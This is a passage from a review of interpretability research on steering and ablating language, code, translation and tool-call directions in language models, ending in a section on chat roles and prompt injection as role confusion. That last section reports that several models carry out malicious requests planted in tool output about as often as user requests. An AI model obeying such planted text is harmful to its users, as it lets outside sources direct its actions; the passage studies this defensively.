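Srivastav looked for a single direction that separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B, a model with 24 layers. The method was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Srivastav computed 150 of these at each layer from 20,000 pairs of sentences and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The push was

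h′ = h + αΔd

where d is the direction and Δ is the average distance between English and Chinese texts along it. With this scaling, α = 1 is a push as large as the natural gap between the languages.

Srivastav generated 1.26 million texts, varying the layer, steering strength and prompt. On English prompts, the unsteered model wrote no Chinese. Steering at layer 18 with strength α = 5 made 99.4 percent of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for random directions of the same length. On Chinese prompts, 89.0 percent of the unsteered model's characters were Chinese. Steering the opposite way at layer 18 cut this to 0.1 percent, while random directions left it at 86.6 percent. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the steering, not just its size.

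The direction also works between languages that share an alphabet. Pushing toward Spanish at layer 17 with α = 3 produced text that an automatic classifier labeled Spanish with probability 1.000. This switch can't be explained by the direction only promoting characters from a different script, as a switch to Chinese might be. Llama 3.2 1B gave similar results, but the evidence is weaker because random pushes in its late layers also changed the language somewhat.

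The pushes are large compared with the natural gap. At layers 17 to 20, the settings that Srivastav singles out for good text used α = 3 toward Chinese and α = 2 toward English. The reason may be similar to that in the worked example, where a push along x alone had to exceed the natural gap because y still indicated English. At layer 24, the last layer, a push of half the gap raised the Chinese share to 98.1 percent, but stronger pushes made the text collapse into repetition.

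The best layer for steering depends on the languages and the direction. Steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and was very difficult at layer 12. Steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and again at 17 to 21. Steering from Chinese to English was easier and had no similar difficulty, although at layer 12 one answer began in Chinese and switched to English just after the name "Bob Dylan". Srivastav suggests that layer 12 is where the model moves from language-neutral meaning to the grammar of a particular language. The steering results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't test it.

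In Gemma models, changing a single sparse autoencoder feature at one layer switched the output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90 percent of cases. This worked best in the middle to late layers.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had less success in *When Language Representations Interact*. They built directions from the vectors that the model's last step uses to score each token. For each pair of languages, they averaged the differences between the vectors of words and their translations. Pushing along these directions changed the token scores systematically but gave only limited control over the text the model wrote. This may be because the directions came from isolated words. They describe how two vocabularies differ at the output, and may miss what earlier layers use to keep a whole answer in one language.

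Marinov and colleagues also measured how much the directions for 28 language pairs overlap, after correcting for correlations among the vocabulary vectors. When two pairs had no language in common, their directions were mostly close to perpendicular. The remaining overlap was greater between more similar languages, which limits how selective a language direction can be. For example, pushing the model along a direction that involves Spanish may also affect Portuguese.

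### Removing the language signal

In the removal test, Srivastav ablated the language direction at one layer at a time while Qwen responded to Chinese prompts. At early and middle layers, the share of Chinese in its output stayed at the usual 89.0 percent. Only ablation at layer 24 reduced it, to 17.6 percent. In Llama, ablation at the last layer cut the share from 93.4 to 26 percent.

When the model stopped writing Chinese, it mostly switched to English, even though the prompts were in Chinese. Srivastav's ablation sets each activation to its average over the English and Chinese texts, so it doesn't favour English. If neither language were the default, the model would be about equally likely to continue in either. Srivastav concludes that English is the default and that the model needs an active signal to write Chinese, probably because English dominates the training data. Part of the drop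 in Chinese may be due to general disruption, since the last layer is also where steering most easily breaks the text.

Two kinds of redundancy could explain why ablation at earlier layers has no effect. Other directions in the same layer may also carry the language, as coordinate y did in the worked example. Or later layers may restore the missing signal, because attention can retrieve the language from elsewhere in the text. When the ablation is at the last layer, no later layer can restore the signal. Ablating the direction at every layer at once, as Jalal-Kamali did for clarifying questions, would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would stop later layers from restoring the signal along that direction but leave the other directions untouched. Srivastav favours the first explanation, partly because ablating the direction for Spanish left much of the Spanish in place.

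Deng and colleagues did find clear damage when they removed a language's top two features at single layers. The model became much worse at predicting existing text in that language, while its predictions in other languages hardly changed. The size of the effect varied greatly between layers. The two results are compatible, because a model can predict Chinese text less well and still write in Chinese.

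The two ablations also differ in strength. Deng and colleagues set the projection to zero, regardless of the average. If non-French text lies near zero along the French direction, this moves a French text all the way to the non-French value. Srivastav's ablation moves a text only to the midpoint between two languages.

The French features of Gemma 2 2B give more direct evidence of redundancy. In some layers, removing two of them together made the model worse at predicting French text by more than the sum of the separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects added up. A threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose each feature contributes 3 to a French signal and later layers need at least 2. Removing either feature leaves 3, which does no harm, but removing both leaves 0, which is below the threshold.

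### English first, then content, then the final language

Most of these experiments used text that stays in one language. In translation, the input and output languages differ, and the model also has to determine what to say. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) used translation to study the order in which language and content become available inside a model.

They gave Gemma 3 4B prompts with five sample translations, a new sentence, and the name of the target language followed by a colon. For each sentence, they paired a translation direction the model handled well with one it handled badly, such as Hindi to English with Kashmiri to Chinese. They then used activation patching, copying the residual vector at the end of the successful prompt into the same place in the failing prompt, at one layer, and let the model write. They changed only this vector, before the first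 word of the output, and left all later steps alone.

The copied vector might carry the target language, the content of the sentence, or both. To separate them, Qian and Scherrer copied "shuffled" vectors from prompts with the same pair of languages but a different sentence, so that the vector had the right language but the wrong content. They also tried copying the average vector of all successful prompts, and adding the difference between the mean vectors of successful and failing prompts.

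When the successful prompts asked for English, patching had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, all four versions began to switch the output into English, and 68 to 94 percent of outputs eventually switched, depending on the language pair. Qian and Scherrer scored the outputs against correct English translations using chrF++, which measures shared words and letter sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. At layer 16, both the matched and the shuffled vectors raised the score by 28.5 points. The shuffled vector worked because the model still took the content from the rest of the prompt. The difference in means worked equally well, so a single direction was enough to make the model write English.

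The effect on content appeared one layer later, at layer 17. In this test, both prompts asked for the same target language, so only the content could improve. The matched and shuffled vectors had nearly the same effect at layer 16, but at layer 17 the matched vector raised the score by 1.8 points while the shuffled one lowered it by 2.4.

A four-choice reading test showed the same step more clearly, using questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Copying the matched vector gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. With shuffled vectors, accuracy never rose far above the 25 percent expected by chance.

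When the successful prompts asked for a language other than English, patching switched the output less often, and usually only from layers 22 to 24. It turned Khmer into Chinese in 44 percent of cases, but Norwegian Nynorsk into Swedish in only 12 percent and Ukrainian into Russian in 8 percent. The layer range for these two closely related pairs is therefore based on few cases.

Results from a second method, the "logit lens", also support the late stage. This method applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. When Gemma translated from English to Russian, the combined probability of Cyrillic tokens was at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

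| Model | Layers | English appears | Content appears | Final language appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same in all three models, although in Llama the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13. The table lists the layers at which information takes effect at the end of the prompt, but the model may compute it earlier, at other tokens.

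Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default that the model later overrides. Patching alone can't establish this, because the copied vectors came from prompts that asked for English and could contain that request instead of a default. The logit lens is more informative. When the model translated from English to Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33, though the English source sentence may have contributed. Srivastav's ablation is better evidence for a default, because English appeared in response to Chinese prompts.

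The order also fits some of Srivastav's steering results. Qwen was easy to steer toward English in the middle layers, and steering toward Chinese worked best in the late layers. But steering toward Spanish worked early, at layers 5 to 7, which doesn't fit the order.

### The signal that sparse features miss

The English signal at layers 15 and 16 behaves like one direction, so a few sparse autoencoder features might be expected to reproduce it. Qian and Scherrer tested this with a dictionary of 262,000 features. Let r be the difference in means between successful and failing prompts, and r̂ the best approximation to r that the 50 top-ranked feature directions can give. The quality of the approximation is

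R² = 1 − |r − r̂|² / |r|²

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the features capture nothing.

| Difference between prompts | Layer | R² with 50 features | Does copying the whole vector change the language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful ones ask for English | 13 | 0.80 | Hardly ever |
| Successful ones ask for English | 15 | 0.48 | Begins to |
| Successful ones ask for English | 16 | 0.54 | Usually |
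| Successful ones ask for English | 17 | 0.76 | Usually |
| Swedish against Nynorsk, Russian against Ukrainian | 24–25 | 0.91–0.95 | Hardly ever |

The features describe the English signal worst at the layers where it starts to change the output. They still capture some of it, since 50 random directions in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional space would give an R² of only about 0.02. But adding the features for English, removing those for the other language, or doing both left the share of English outputs at 0 to 5 percent, the same as without any intervention. Using up to 100 features or making the intervention four times as strong did not help. Copying or adding whole vectors raised the share to 76 to 97 percent.

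Sparse features capture the difference between closely related languages almost perfectly, but changing them did not change the language the model wrote in. Copying the whole vector produced the other language in only 6 to 7 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 3 percent without patching, so a poor choice of features cannot explain the failure.

The version of this signal that affects the output may be at other tokens. The experiment's design could also explain the result. The experiment patched the model only once, before the first output token, and sentences in Nynorsk and Swedish often begin with the same word. Later tokens then also determine which of the two languages the model writes in, and at those tokens it can still attend to a prompt that names Nynorsk and contains five translations into it. A switch to English usually shows from the first word, and the model then continues in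 English because the preceding text is English, as happened with Chinese in Liu's experiment.

The failure of sparse features may reflect the autoencoder more than the model, because a different dictionary might contain a feature for the English signal. The result also held in Qwen, but Qwen's autoencoder reproduced the activations much less accurately. Llama's autoencoder was too inaccurate to run the test. The result does not contradict the successful single-feature steering in Gemma models, because steering usually continues at every token, which gives a feature many more chances to affect the text.

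### Before an unintended language switch

Models sometimes switch into a language the user didn't ask for, such as when a few Chinese characters appear in a Thai answer. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, used their language features to study these unintended switches in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They collected responses that had switched into Chinese, lined them up at the first Chinese token, and averaged the Chinese feature's pre-activation at each position before it. They used the pre-activation because the feature's cut-off hides values below zero, which also carry information.

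In all five models, the average rose over the tokens before the switch. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the same analysis in *Qwen-Scope*, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, and suggest that the rise could be a precursor of a switch.

The value at the last token before the switch is weak evidence of a precursor. The model computes the first Chinese token from its activations at that position, so a high value there may just reflect the choice to switch. Only a rise at earlier tokens would give advance warning. Averaging may also make that rise look smoother than it is, because if the feature jumped abruptly in each response, but at different distances from the switch, the average would still climb gradually.

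*SASFT* and *Qwen-Scope* both analyze only responses that did switch, and neither reports how often the same rise occurs when no switch follows. For instance, the Chinese feature might also rise in an English answer about a Chinese poem. Because unintended switches are rare, the frequency of such rises largely determines how many of a monitor's alarms would be false.

The evidence that the feature influences these switches is stronger. Deng and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the Chinese feature's direction at the last layer, at the token just before each slip. The larger the multiple, the fewer responses switched to Chinese. Subtracting the English feature had little effect. They call this ablation, but they subtracted a fixed amount instead of removing however much of the feature was present, so the method steers the model away from Chinese. It also relied on knowing in advance where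 the slip would occur.

They then added the Chinese direction at a randomly chosen token in 100 responses that contained no unwanted Chinese. This caused switches in every model, and larger additions caused more switches. Adding the English direction instead did very little. Together, the experiments show that the feature can both cause and prevent switches at the last layer, but they don't show what makes the feature rise.

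*Qwen-Scope* also describes using the feature to diagnose a fault. A Qwen3 model had mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. Ranking the features by activation identified one for Chinese, and suppressing it produced an answer entirely in English. In a second example, activating a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story written in modern Chinese, so some features distinguish varieties within a language.

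### Training the feature down

Suppressing a feature during generation requires an intervention every time the model runs. Deng and colleagues instead changed the model itself, by adding a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. For a token in language j, the penalty for an unwanted language's feature s is

max(0, f(s) − α(j))

where f(s) is the feature's pre-activation and α(j) is its average pre-activation on text in language j. If the Chinese feature averages −2 on Thai text, a Thai token with a value of 3 adds a penalty of 5, and a token with a value of −2.5 adds nothing. The average makes a better limit than zero, because a value of zero may already be unusually high. With a limit of zero, one Gemma model switched to Russian more often than after ordinary fine-tuning.

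The experiments covered five models, three unwanted languages (Chinese, Russian and Korean) and two sizes of training set, for a total of 30 settings. After ordinary fine-tuning, between 0.05 and 3.45 percent of responses contained the unwanted language. The penalty cut this share by more than half in 23 settings. The smallest reduction was 19 percent, and in one setting the unwanted language disappeared.

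Deng and colleagues also tried penalising the probability of Chinese, Russian or Korean tokens directly, without looking inside the model. The feature penalty did better in all 30 settings. This is good evidence that the feature is useful for training, but weaker evidence that the original model relied on it, because fine-tuning changes many weights and may reduce language switching in other ways.

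Some of the percentages represent very few responses that switched language. For Russian, each model wrote 27,568 responses, eight for each prompt, so the fall from 0.05 to 0.01 percent in Gemma 2 9B with the smaller training set is a fall from about 14 responses to about 3. A single character in the wrong script counts as a switch, but a slip from French into English is not counted because both use the Latin alphabet.

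### What controlling the language costs

Training models to activate the Chinese feature less had mixed effects on their other abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, with the smaller training set, accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 4.1 points on programming, but fell by 2.3 points on logic and 1.6 points on maths. Gains and losses of this size appeared across models, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the method preserves multilingual ability.

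Translation is a partial exception. Training Gemma 2 9B to avoid Russian, with the larger training set, lowered its translation score (BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation) from 30.5 to 22.9. Qwen3 8B lost 3.9 and 4.6 points in the two settings with Korean. In most other settings, the score fell much less or not at all.

Steering a running model at every token and in every context also disturbs text that needs no correction. Deng and colleagues tried to limit this damage by using the language features as a gate. To move a text from French to Japanese, for example, they added the steering vector only at tokens where the top French features were active. They compared gated steering at three layers with ordinary steering at one layer, in 27 combinations of model and language. Gated steering succeeded more often in 21 combinations and harmed the prediction of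 other languages less in 25.

For Japanese in Gemma 2 2B, adding the gate raised the success rate from 86.1 to 89.2 percent and lowered the prediction error on other languages from 5.4 to 4.0. If the error is in the usual natural-log units, the model gave the correct next token about four times as much probability, on average, with the gate as without it. These figures compare two ways of steering, so they don't measure all the harm steering does compared with leaving the model alone.

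Srivastav checked steered text mainly for repetition, which stayed low in the best settings, but low repetition doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same when the language changes. One Chinese prompt stated that the Swedish Academy had given up trying to reach Bob Dylan about his 2016 Nobel Prize. The unsteered model disputed the story but said correctly, in Chinese, that Dylan had won the prize. When Srivastav steered the model toward English at layer 18, it wrote that Dylan had never received the prize. The same small model might have made this mistake if asked in English, so the example doesn't prove that steering caused the error. It does show that checking only for fluency and the right language can miss factual errors.

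In another example, Llama refused a harmful request in Spanish, and after a push toward English it still refused, but in English. One example is little evidence for Srivastav's broader conclusion that language and safety behaviour are independent inside the model.

The steering experiments of Srivastav and of Deng and colleagues did not include scores on maths, reasoning or programming tasks. A direct test of whether steering lowers accuracy would compare a model's accuracy when prompted to answer in Spanish with its accuracy when steered to do so. Work on other behaviours gives some reason to expect a loss of accuracy. *Qwen-Scope* reports that using feature steering to generate better training answers could make the text less fluent and was not enough to produce correct answers on tasks with several precise steps.

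## Code, prose and translation: switches for the kind of task

When a user asks how to sort a list of names, a model can explain the steps in English or write a Python program. No published experiment appears to test whether a single internal variable controls this choice. Researchers have better evidence for two narrower claims: that models detect when they are reading code, and that pushing a model's activations along one direction can change which programming language it writes.

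Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on code, including one for Go. These neurons show that a model detects code in its input, but not what makes it write code. Many of them stop firing inside comments, so a code detector based on them could classify comments within a program as prose.

### Choosing a programming language or library

In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) computed directions for five choices. One was between Python and C++. The others were between libraries (collections of ready-made code): PyTorch or TensorFlow, Matplotlib or Seaborn, NumPy or CuPy, and C++'s standard library (STL) or Boost. They tested CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

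For each choice, they took the difference in means between prompts that asked for one option and prompts that asked for the other, using the last few tokens of each prompt. They used half of the prompts to choose the best layer for steering and the other half to measure the effect. Neutral prompts named neither option. For Python and C++, these were existing programming problems without the function signature, which would have revealed the language. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged which option each answer used.

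Without steering, the models strongly favoured common options such as Python and NumPy, and rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering shifted the output toward the chosen option in all three models. In CodeGemma it often determined the choice almost completely. The effect was also strong but more lopsided in Qwen, and weaker and less even in Llama.

Common options were generally easier to produce than rare ones. This could be because rare options start at a lower probability, even if their directions work equally well. If a push adds 4 to the log-odds of the chosen option, an option that starts at −2 ends at +2, a probability of 88 percent. A rarer option that starts at −6 ends at −2, a probability of 12 percent.

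Rahman and colleagues also steered the model against the prompt, for example toward C++ when the user had asked for Python. Steering often overrode the user's request, especially for common options, but it was less reliable for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy.

To see how steering strength affects quality, they varied α from 1 to 4.5 for Matplotlib and Seaborn in CodeGemma. Higher values produced the chosen library more often, but beyond a moderate level the programs became repetitive or incomplete. They did not rescale the difference in means, so α = 1 is already a push as large as the average gap between the two sets of prompts. The judge checked only which language or library an answer used, so the results don't show how many of the steered programs worked.

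Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, provide some evidence that steering can change a program's language and keep its function. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to restate a Python program and steered every layer toward JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. Of 15 randomly chosen programs with the top rating, 14 ran and passed at least five tests, and the other did so after one extra curly brace was removed. These tests did not cover programs with lower ratings.

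They compared five ways of finding the direction. Methods that fit a predictor to labelled examples did better than the difference in means. All five methods worked for human languages, but principal component analysis, which Srivastav used successfully for English and Chinese, produced no valid JavaScript translations. So when pushing a model toward a programming language fails, the cause may be a badly chosen direction, and a better one may still exist.

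### When a random direction also works

Rahman and colleagues compared steered output with unsteered output, not with output steered in random directions. A random direction would be unlikely to make a model choose Boost, so their results probably depend on the specific direction they used. But a related experiment shows that successful steering can be misleading.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered four models toward C++ on problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The prompts named no language. With a fixed strength, steering succeeded on 57 percent of problems on average. They then let the strength depend on the activation:

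h′ = h + (c · h + b) d

Here d is the fixed steering direction, and training sets the vector c and the number b at each layer. Training on only ten problems with C++ solutions raised the success rate to 62.5 percent.

Random directions with a trained strength did about as well on this task. At a fixed strength, random directions succeeded 23 to 36 percent of the time across all 11 tasks in the study, compared with 51 to 74 percent for fitted directions. Training the strength likely helps because it finds amounts of d that later layers happen to turn into C++, even if d has no connection with C++. The task-specific part of the intervention is then in c and b. A trained intervention can therefore change the programming language without revealing the variable that the model normally uses.

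### What the language directions cannot show

A direction computed by subtracting C++ activations from Python activations is unlikely to contain a general code switch, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two share. Suppose the first coordinate separates code from prose and the second separates Python from C++. Python prompts are at (5, 2), C++ prompts at (5, −2) and prose at (−5, 0). Subtracting C++ from Python gives (0, 4), and adding that to the prose state gives (−5, 4), which is still prose. The direction would select Python only if something else had already selected code.

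Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, describe a program's internal state in a similar way:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy)

The function is what the program computes, such as the sum of a number's digits. The strategy is whether it uses a loop or recursion, in which a function calls itself. Z₀ is everything the programming tasks have in common. A variable that selects code over prose would be part of Z₀, so it would cancel out of every comparison between the tasks.

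They tested the other terms by editing the stored keys and values that attention reads from earlier tokens. Every prompt ended with the same text. After the model had processed the prompt, they blocked its access to the task description, so it had to rely on what it had stored at the shared ending, which they then edited. To replace one function with another, they used the average difference between the two functions in other programming languages. For instance, they could use Java and Rust prompts to change what a C++ program would compute.

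The edits to function, language and strategy each worked alone in two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7, which has a different architecture. Together, the function and language edits could make the model write a program for the chosen function in the chosen language from a prompt that specified neither. A program counted as a success only if it passed six tests. Combining all three edits was much harder. The same edits failed in Pythia 6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

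This is good evidence that language and content are separable, but the edits cover many layers and several token positions, so they are much less compact than one neuron or one direction. They also carry some unintended information. When Gemma wrote a Java program under a strategy edit taken from Haskell, the program's style was closer to Haskell than when Gemma was asked directly for a loop.

### Neurons for one programming language

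If "code" were a single mode with a separate setting for the programming language, each language might have its own small set of neurons. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such sets in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven programming languages (including HTML) and English.

They measured how often each neuron was active on text in each language and scaled these rates to sum to 1. For the scaled rates p₁, p₂ and so on, they computed the entropy

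−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

which is low if a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. A neuron active only on Rust scores 0, and one equally active on all twelve languages scores about 2.5. A neuron equally active on Java and C#, and on nothing else, scores about 0.7. That is still low, so the method can select a neuron that two languages share.

For most programming languages in Llama, removing the neurons selected for the language raised the prediction error mainly in that language. The separation was much weaker for C# and Java, which also overlap most with other languages inside the model. Kargaran and colleagues took 581 programs, each written in seven languages, and measured how often a program's closest match in another language was its translation. C# scored highest overall, with Java and the other C-like languages close behind. Neurons that help with C# therefore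 tend to help with similar languages too.

CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 trained further, mainly on code. Only English had a clearly separate set of neurons in this model, and removing those neurons did little harm to its predictions of code. This is some evidence that prose and code rely on different neurons, but it concerns the prediction of existing text, not what determines whether the model writes prose or code.

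Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, argue that activity alone is a poor guide to a neuron's importance. They scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the gradient of the prediction error. For a small activation, this product approximates how much the error would change if the activation were set to zero. The score is better suited to removal tests than to the strong pushes for which Liu found gradients misleading.

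They removed the selected neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and gave it programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed all tests.

| Neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 2,290 for C++ | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| 1,008 for Java | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
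| 4,656 for Python | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| 315 for Go | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| 12,087 shared by all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12,087 at random | 14.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

The Go neurons are the most selective. Removing 315 of them left the model almost unable to write working Go programs, while its Python and Java scores hardly changed. Java also has some neurons of its own, so the earlier failure to isolate them was partly due to the method. Yin and colleagues did not test C#.

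Other sets of neurons overlap heavily. Removing the C++ neurons also damaged Java, and removing the Python neurons did almost as much damage to JavaScript as to Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, however, removing the Python neurons left JavaScript almost unchanged, at 97.0 percent compared with 98.2. "Code" therefore looks more like a family of overlapping modes than one uniform mode, and the overlaps differ between models.

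Removing the shared neurons stopped both models from solving any problem in any of the five languages, but this doesn't show that these neurons are the missing code switch. The models may still have been trying to write code and produced programs that failed. Part of the collapse is probably general damage, since removing the same number of random neurons cut Llama's scores by more than half. If the shared neurons selected code, a model without them should still write good prose, but Yin and colleagues measured only programming.

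### Starting a translation

Translation has a better candidate for a variable that starts a task. When a user asks Gemma 2 2B to translate a sentence, it sometimes replies to it, elaborates on its topic or continues it instead. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that keep the model on the task.

They began with 98 English sentences and prompts to translate them into Chinese. They kept every feature that was active in at least 60 percent of the prompts at one or more of three places: the end of the source sentence, the name of the target language and the end of the prompt. This left 1,004 candidates. For each candidate j, they forced the activation to a high value A and measured the change in the autoencoder's output:

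v = (A − aⱼ) wⱼ

Here aⱼ is the feature's normal activation and wⱼ is its direction. They grouped these changes by layer and kept only the 45 features whose changes pointed nearly in their group's main direction.

Wu and colleagues intended this filter to find features with a consistent effect across contexts. But the formula makes v lie along wⱼ for every text, so the filter finds features that resemble one another. Evidence that these features affect translation has to come from interventions.

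That evidence is fairly strong. Setting the most closely aligned features in layer 25 to zero raised the rate of failed translations by 48 percentage points, while doing the same to features with low alignment had little effect. The failures, which Wu and colleagues call hallucinations, included irrelevant answers, untranslated text and output in the wrong language.

Doubling a single feature in layer 12 had the opposite effect. Failures fell from 19 to 10 percent for translation into Chinese, from 31 to 18 percent for Japanese, from 29 to 16 percent for Russian and from 42 to 29 percent for Arabic. Wu and colleagues had found the feature using only Chinese translations, but doubling it also reduced failures in the other three languages, so it can't simply be a feature for writing Chinese.

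Doubling the feature also made the model more likely to begin its answer with a label such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the share of answers with such a label rose from 46 to 77 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the label commits the model to the task, much as a few words of Chinese were enough to keep Qwen writing Chinese in Liu's experiment. If the label has this effect, the feature may matter mainly because it produces the label. Adding the label to the answer without changing the feature would test this.

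Doubling a feature's activation can strengthen a feature that is already active but can't turn on an inactive one, because twice zero is still zero. All the prompts asked for a translation, so the experiment shows that the feature helps the model carry out such a request. It doesn't show that the feature can start a translation nobody asked for.

Starting a translation is separate from selecting its language. Suppose a user asks for a Chinese translation of "Where is the station?" The model might answer the question in Chinese instead of translating it, or it might translate it into French. Wu and colleagues counted both as failures, so their main figures don't show how much the feature improves task selection and language selection separately.

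The feature's activation also helps identify which examples a model should be trained on. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 20,000 good translations that activated its translation features least. The failure rate fell to 0.9 percent, compared with 2.1 percent when they chose examples by quality alone and 3.6 percent when they chose at random. The 2B model's features also helped them choose training data for Gemma 2 9B, but gave no advantage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

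### Running code or answering in text

The closest causal test of code against prose comes from models that can use tools. These models can answer a question directly or write a short message that makes another program search the web, do a calculation or run Python code. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a direction that controls whether the model calls a tool.

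A direction for tool calls can be found by ranking a few thousand questions by the probability that the model will begin its answer with the token that opens a tool call, then taking the difference in mean activations between the top and bottom of the ranking. In Qwen3-4B, pushing activations along this direction raised the share of questions with a tool call from 7 to 82 percent, and an equally strong push the other way lowered it to zero.

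On questions about sorting words or working with dates, the push made Qwen write Python, with 90 percent of its calls going to the Python tool. But on factual questions it produced web searches, and on arithmetic problems, calculator expressions. The direction also affected the use of six tools that weren't used to find it, including email and weather. In Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, even a strong push rarely led to Python. The direction therefore selects tool use, and the model writes code only if it then chooses a tool that needs code.

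When Chen and colleagues removed the direction, the share of questions with a tool call rose from 5 to 11 percent in Qwen and from 37 to 90 percent in Gemma. Their ablation formula left out the average μ, so it set every projection to zero. The average projection was below zero in both models, so this change pushed them toward calling a tool, and the increase does not show that the direction normally prevents tool use. When they set every projection to its average instead, the rates were 3 percent in Qwen and 61 percent in Gemma. Both models still called tools on some questions and not others, so they must also use information outside this direction.

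Other studies have also read and steered a model's choice to use a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), probes predicted the choice from a wide range of layers and token positions, and steering could reverse it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes could detect the choice before the model began its visible reasoning. A model's written reasons for using a tool may therefore come after the choice.

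Pushing a model toward a different tool can change the first token it writes without changing its choice of tool. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a single push at the last layer, just before the answer. If the new tool's name began with "get", as in "get_request", the model could write "get" and then complete the name of the original tool, "get_weather".

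Researchers can also control the choice through words. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a probe predicts whether a question needs a tool, and the system starts the model's answer with a sentence that commits it to using a tool or answering without one. *CodeSteer* (2025) uses a separate model to prompt the main model to solve a problem either by writing code or by reasoning in text. Neither method identifies an internal variable that controls the choice.

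A direct test of a code switch would use pairs of requests that differ only in whether they ask for an explanation or a program. Researchers would compute a direction from these pairs and add it to the model's activations as it answers neutral questions, such as how to sort a list of names, with no tools available. If the direction is a general code switch, adding it should make the model write programs more often than adding a random vector of the same length does, and in several languages, depending on the context. Removing it when the model is asked for a program should produce sensible prose instead of broken code.

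### Output formats

There is even less evidence about formats. Liu's search found no single neuron that turns prose into JSON. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies features for Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, by comparing the same answers with and without this formatting. These features show that a model can detect a format. However, they come from reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, so they don't show that the features would make another model write in that format.

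*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) comes closer to a change of format, with a direction that moves a model from wordy English reasoning toward short mathematical notation. However, the model itself wrote the wordy examples used to find the direction and GPT-4o wrote the short ones, so the direction could also reflect differences in length and in the two models' styles.

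## Chat role: whose words the model takes the text to be

A language model receives a whole chat as one stream of tokens. Software inserts tags to show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. Models that reason and use tools typically have five roles.

| Role | Source of the text | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer | Sets rules that outrank the user's requests |
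| User | The person chatting | Gives instructions within those rules |
| Reasoning | The model, working in private | The model can trust it and act on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model, replying | Answers the user |
| Tool | A program or outside source, such as a webpage | Provides information but can't give orders |

The same words should therefore have different effects in different roles. "Delete the old files" is a request in a user message but only data in a webpage. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models often assign text to the wrong role because they rely on how it sounds rather than on its tag.

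Ye and colleagues recount that roles began as a formatting trick. Around 2020, a model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?" People got answers by formatting the prompt as a script, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. With ChatGPT in 2022, these labels became tags that only software could insert.

Modern tags use special tokens that ordinary text can't produce, so if a webpage contains the same characters as a tag, the model receives them as ordinary tokens. A model could therefore find the role of any text by looking back to the last special token and reading the role name next to it. A network with only two layers could do this, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026).

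Yet models remain vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text from a source with little authority gets a model to obey it. Edelman and colleagues compared how often models carried out malicious requests from the user and the same requests planted in tool output. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 28.6 percent for user requests and 29.7 percent for planted ones, so the planted text had about as much authority as the user. Across six recent models, the rate for planted requests was between 63 and 104 percent of the rate for user requests. The test let the attacker insert any text, which some real tools would prevent.

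### Measuring the role a model assigns

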